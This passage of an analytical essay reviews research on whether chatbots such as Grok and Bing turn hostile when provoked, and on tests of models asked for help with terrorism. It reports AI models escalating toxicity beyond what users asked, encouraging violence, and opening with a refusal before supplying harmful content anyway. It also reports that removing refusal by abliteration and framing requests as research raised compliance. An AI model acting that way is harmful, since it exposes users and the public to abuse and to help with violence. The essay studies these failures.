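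That provocation is very mild, but the collection also has harsher ones. One user called Grok an "unsouled machine" and asked how a cartoon mermaid would handle "jewish subversion" of her kingdom. Grok didn't mirror the user's hostility. It answered cheerfully about the mermaid and said the antisemitic part was a conspiracy theory with no place in the story.

An automated classifier flagged only 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09%. None were threats or attacks on someone's identity. The researchers read the flagged replies and found that Grok was rarely toxic without prompting. Some users had asked it to play a character, such as by translating a message of condolence into the style of Snoop Dogg with swear words. In other cases, Grok copied a user's aggressive slang. One user asked why a dead animal's feet were twitching in boiling water, then swore at Grok with a slur. Grok told the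 user to chill and correctly explained the role of muscle proteins, swearing throughout but not attacking the user.

The 0.09% is a share of all Grok's replies, most of which had nothing to do with provocation, so it doesn't measure how often provocation succeeds. The finding that Grok usually deflects comes from reading conversations rather than counting how often it did so. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the worst replies may also be missing, because the platform could have removed them before the data were collected.

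The July incident shows that such a collection, averaged over seven months, can miss a change in a system's behaviour that lasts less than a day. The incident falls within the study period, yet the classifier found no identity attacks. The team was sampling about 150 conversations every six hours at the time, so the 16 hours of faulty instructions would have contributed only around 400 conversations, even if nobody had deleted any.

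A second study, *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues), began after the incident and gives a similar picture. It examined 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025. Users debated with Grok in 13.5% of them and criticised its behaviour in 7.9%. In the conversations the researchers read, Grok often defended its answers by restating the facts, and it apologised when it found that it had made a mistake. But X users received a reply to only about 62% of the posts that mentioned Grok. Usage limits and filters that block replies before anyone sees them could each explain some of the missing replies, so a calm public record can result from restraints outside the model.

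### Who starts the hostility

Older conversations also suggest that models seldom start toxic exchanges. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, studied chats from April to August 2023, mostly with small models moderated much more lightly than ChatGPT. They took 500 conversations that an automated system had scored as toxic, found the most toxic message in each, and read the earlier messages to see what had led to it.

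Users were the main source of toxicity. They wrote toxic messages and often demanded or strongly encouraged toxic replies, for example by telling the model to act as a pirate who had permission to insult them. Some models went further than the user had suggested. When one user wanted funnier names for a newsreel company covering a Second World War battle, the model offered "Sink the Japanese". Toxic replies without any such cue from the user were very rare, and the researchers attributed the ones they found to confusing prompts.

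Users swore in anger at models that had refused a request or given a poor answer, but the models showed that kind of anger only when users told them to, as in role-play. This is some evidence that an insult alone does not make even a lightly moderated model retaliate.

Schneider and colleagues classified only the most toxic message in each conversation, which weakens the evidence. If a user swore at a model and got a milder insult back, they would have classified the user's message. They also selected conversations for toxicity, so their sample can't show how often models reply to an insult without toxicity. Most of what they call provocation is a user inviting the model to be offensive, as with the pirate, rather than attacking it.

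Taken with the studies of Grok, this suggests that provocation usually produces hostility only when combined with something else. In July 2025, the other factor was Grok's instructions to match the tone and not worry about offending people. The I3 Model makes a similar prediction for people. Bing may be an exception, because Microsoft reported no change in its instructions, only long conversations in which users kept pushing. Repeated provocation may have been enough, but Bing may also have had weak restraint from the start.

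### What the incidents leave out

Journalists wrote about Bing and Grok because the chatbots behaved badly, and they don't report it when a chatbot stays polite under prolonged abuse. We therefore can't use the public reports to estimate how likely a provoked model is to turn hostile, or to tell whether Bing was more easily provoked than other chatbots of its time.

Outsiders also rarely know a deployed chatbot's exact input, which includes instructions that users don't see and that the company can change overnight. xAI published the lines it blamed only after the event. Microsoft's explanation of the long sessions doesn't include Bing's instructions. Without the instructions, a reader of a hostile transcript can't tell whether the model failed to follow an instruction to be polite or had no such instruction.

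Neither incident included a controlled comparison. To make one, an experimenter would run the same model with the old and new instructions, on hostile and neutral threads, and count hostile replies and refusals. The companies had the access to do this, but they reported no such results in their public explanations.

### Requested harm, with and without refusal

Tests that send many models the same kinds of request avoid some of these problems. In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026), the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism reports results for 27 models, based on almost 2,500 requests for help with terrorism or violent extremism. Overall, 57% of responses were full refusals. Two open models whose refusal had been removed by abliteration complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

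This fits the laboratory evidence that refusal suppresses a readiness to answer. But removing refusal has side effects, and the overall figures compare two altered models with a varied group rather than with their original versions. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about the cause than the laboratory comparisons of a model before and after ablation.

In another 15% of responses, the model began by refusing and then gave the content anyway, so in some models an opening refusal does not reliably prevent compliance. The refusals suggest that these models had detected a problem, though some may be little more than routine warnings.

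Presenting the same request as research also raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The models might have taken the research purpose as a sign that the request was harmless, or they might have been more inclined to help a researcher.

The testers sent each request once, in English, and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse they had identified. They consider the results a conservative estimate of the risk. But every request asked for harmful help, so even 100% compliance is not evidence that a model would cause harm unprompted.

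Another set of tests came closer to measuring that. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which one chatbot encouraged violence in seven test cases, although the testers had not asked it to suggest methods. The encouragement went beyond what the user had requested, but the study was about users planning attacks, so the chatbot may have been following the direction of the conversation, as Grok did with hateful threads.
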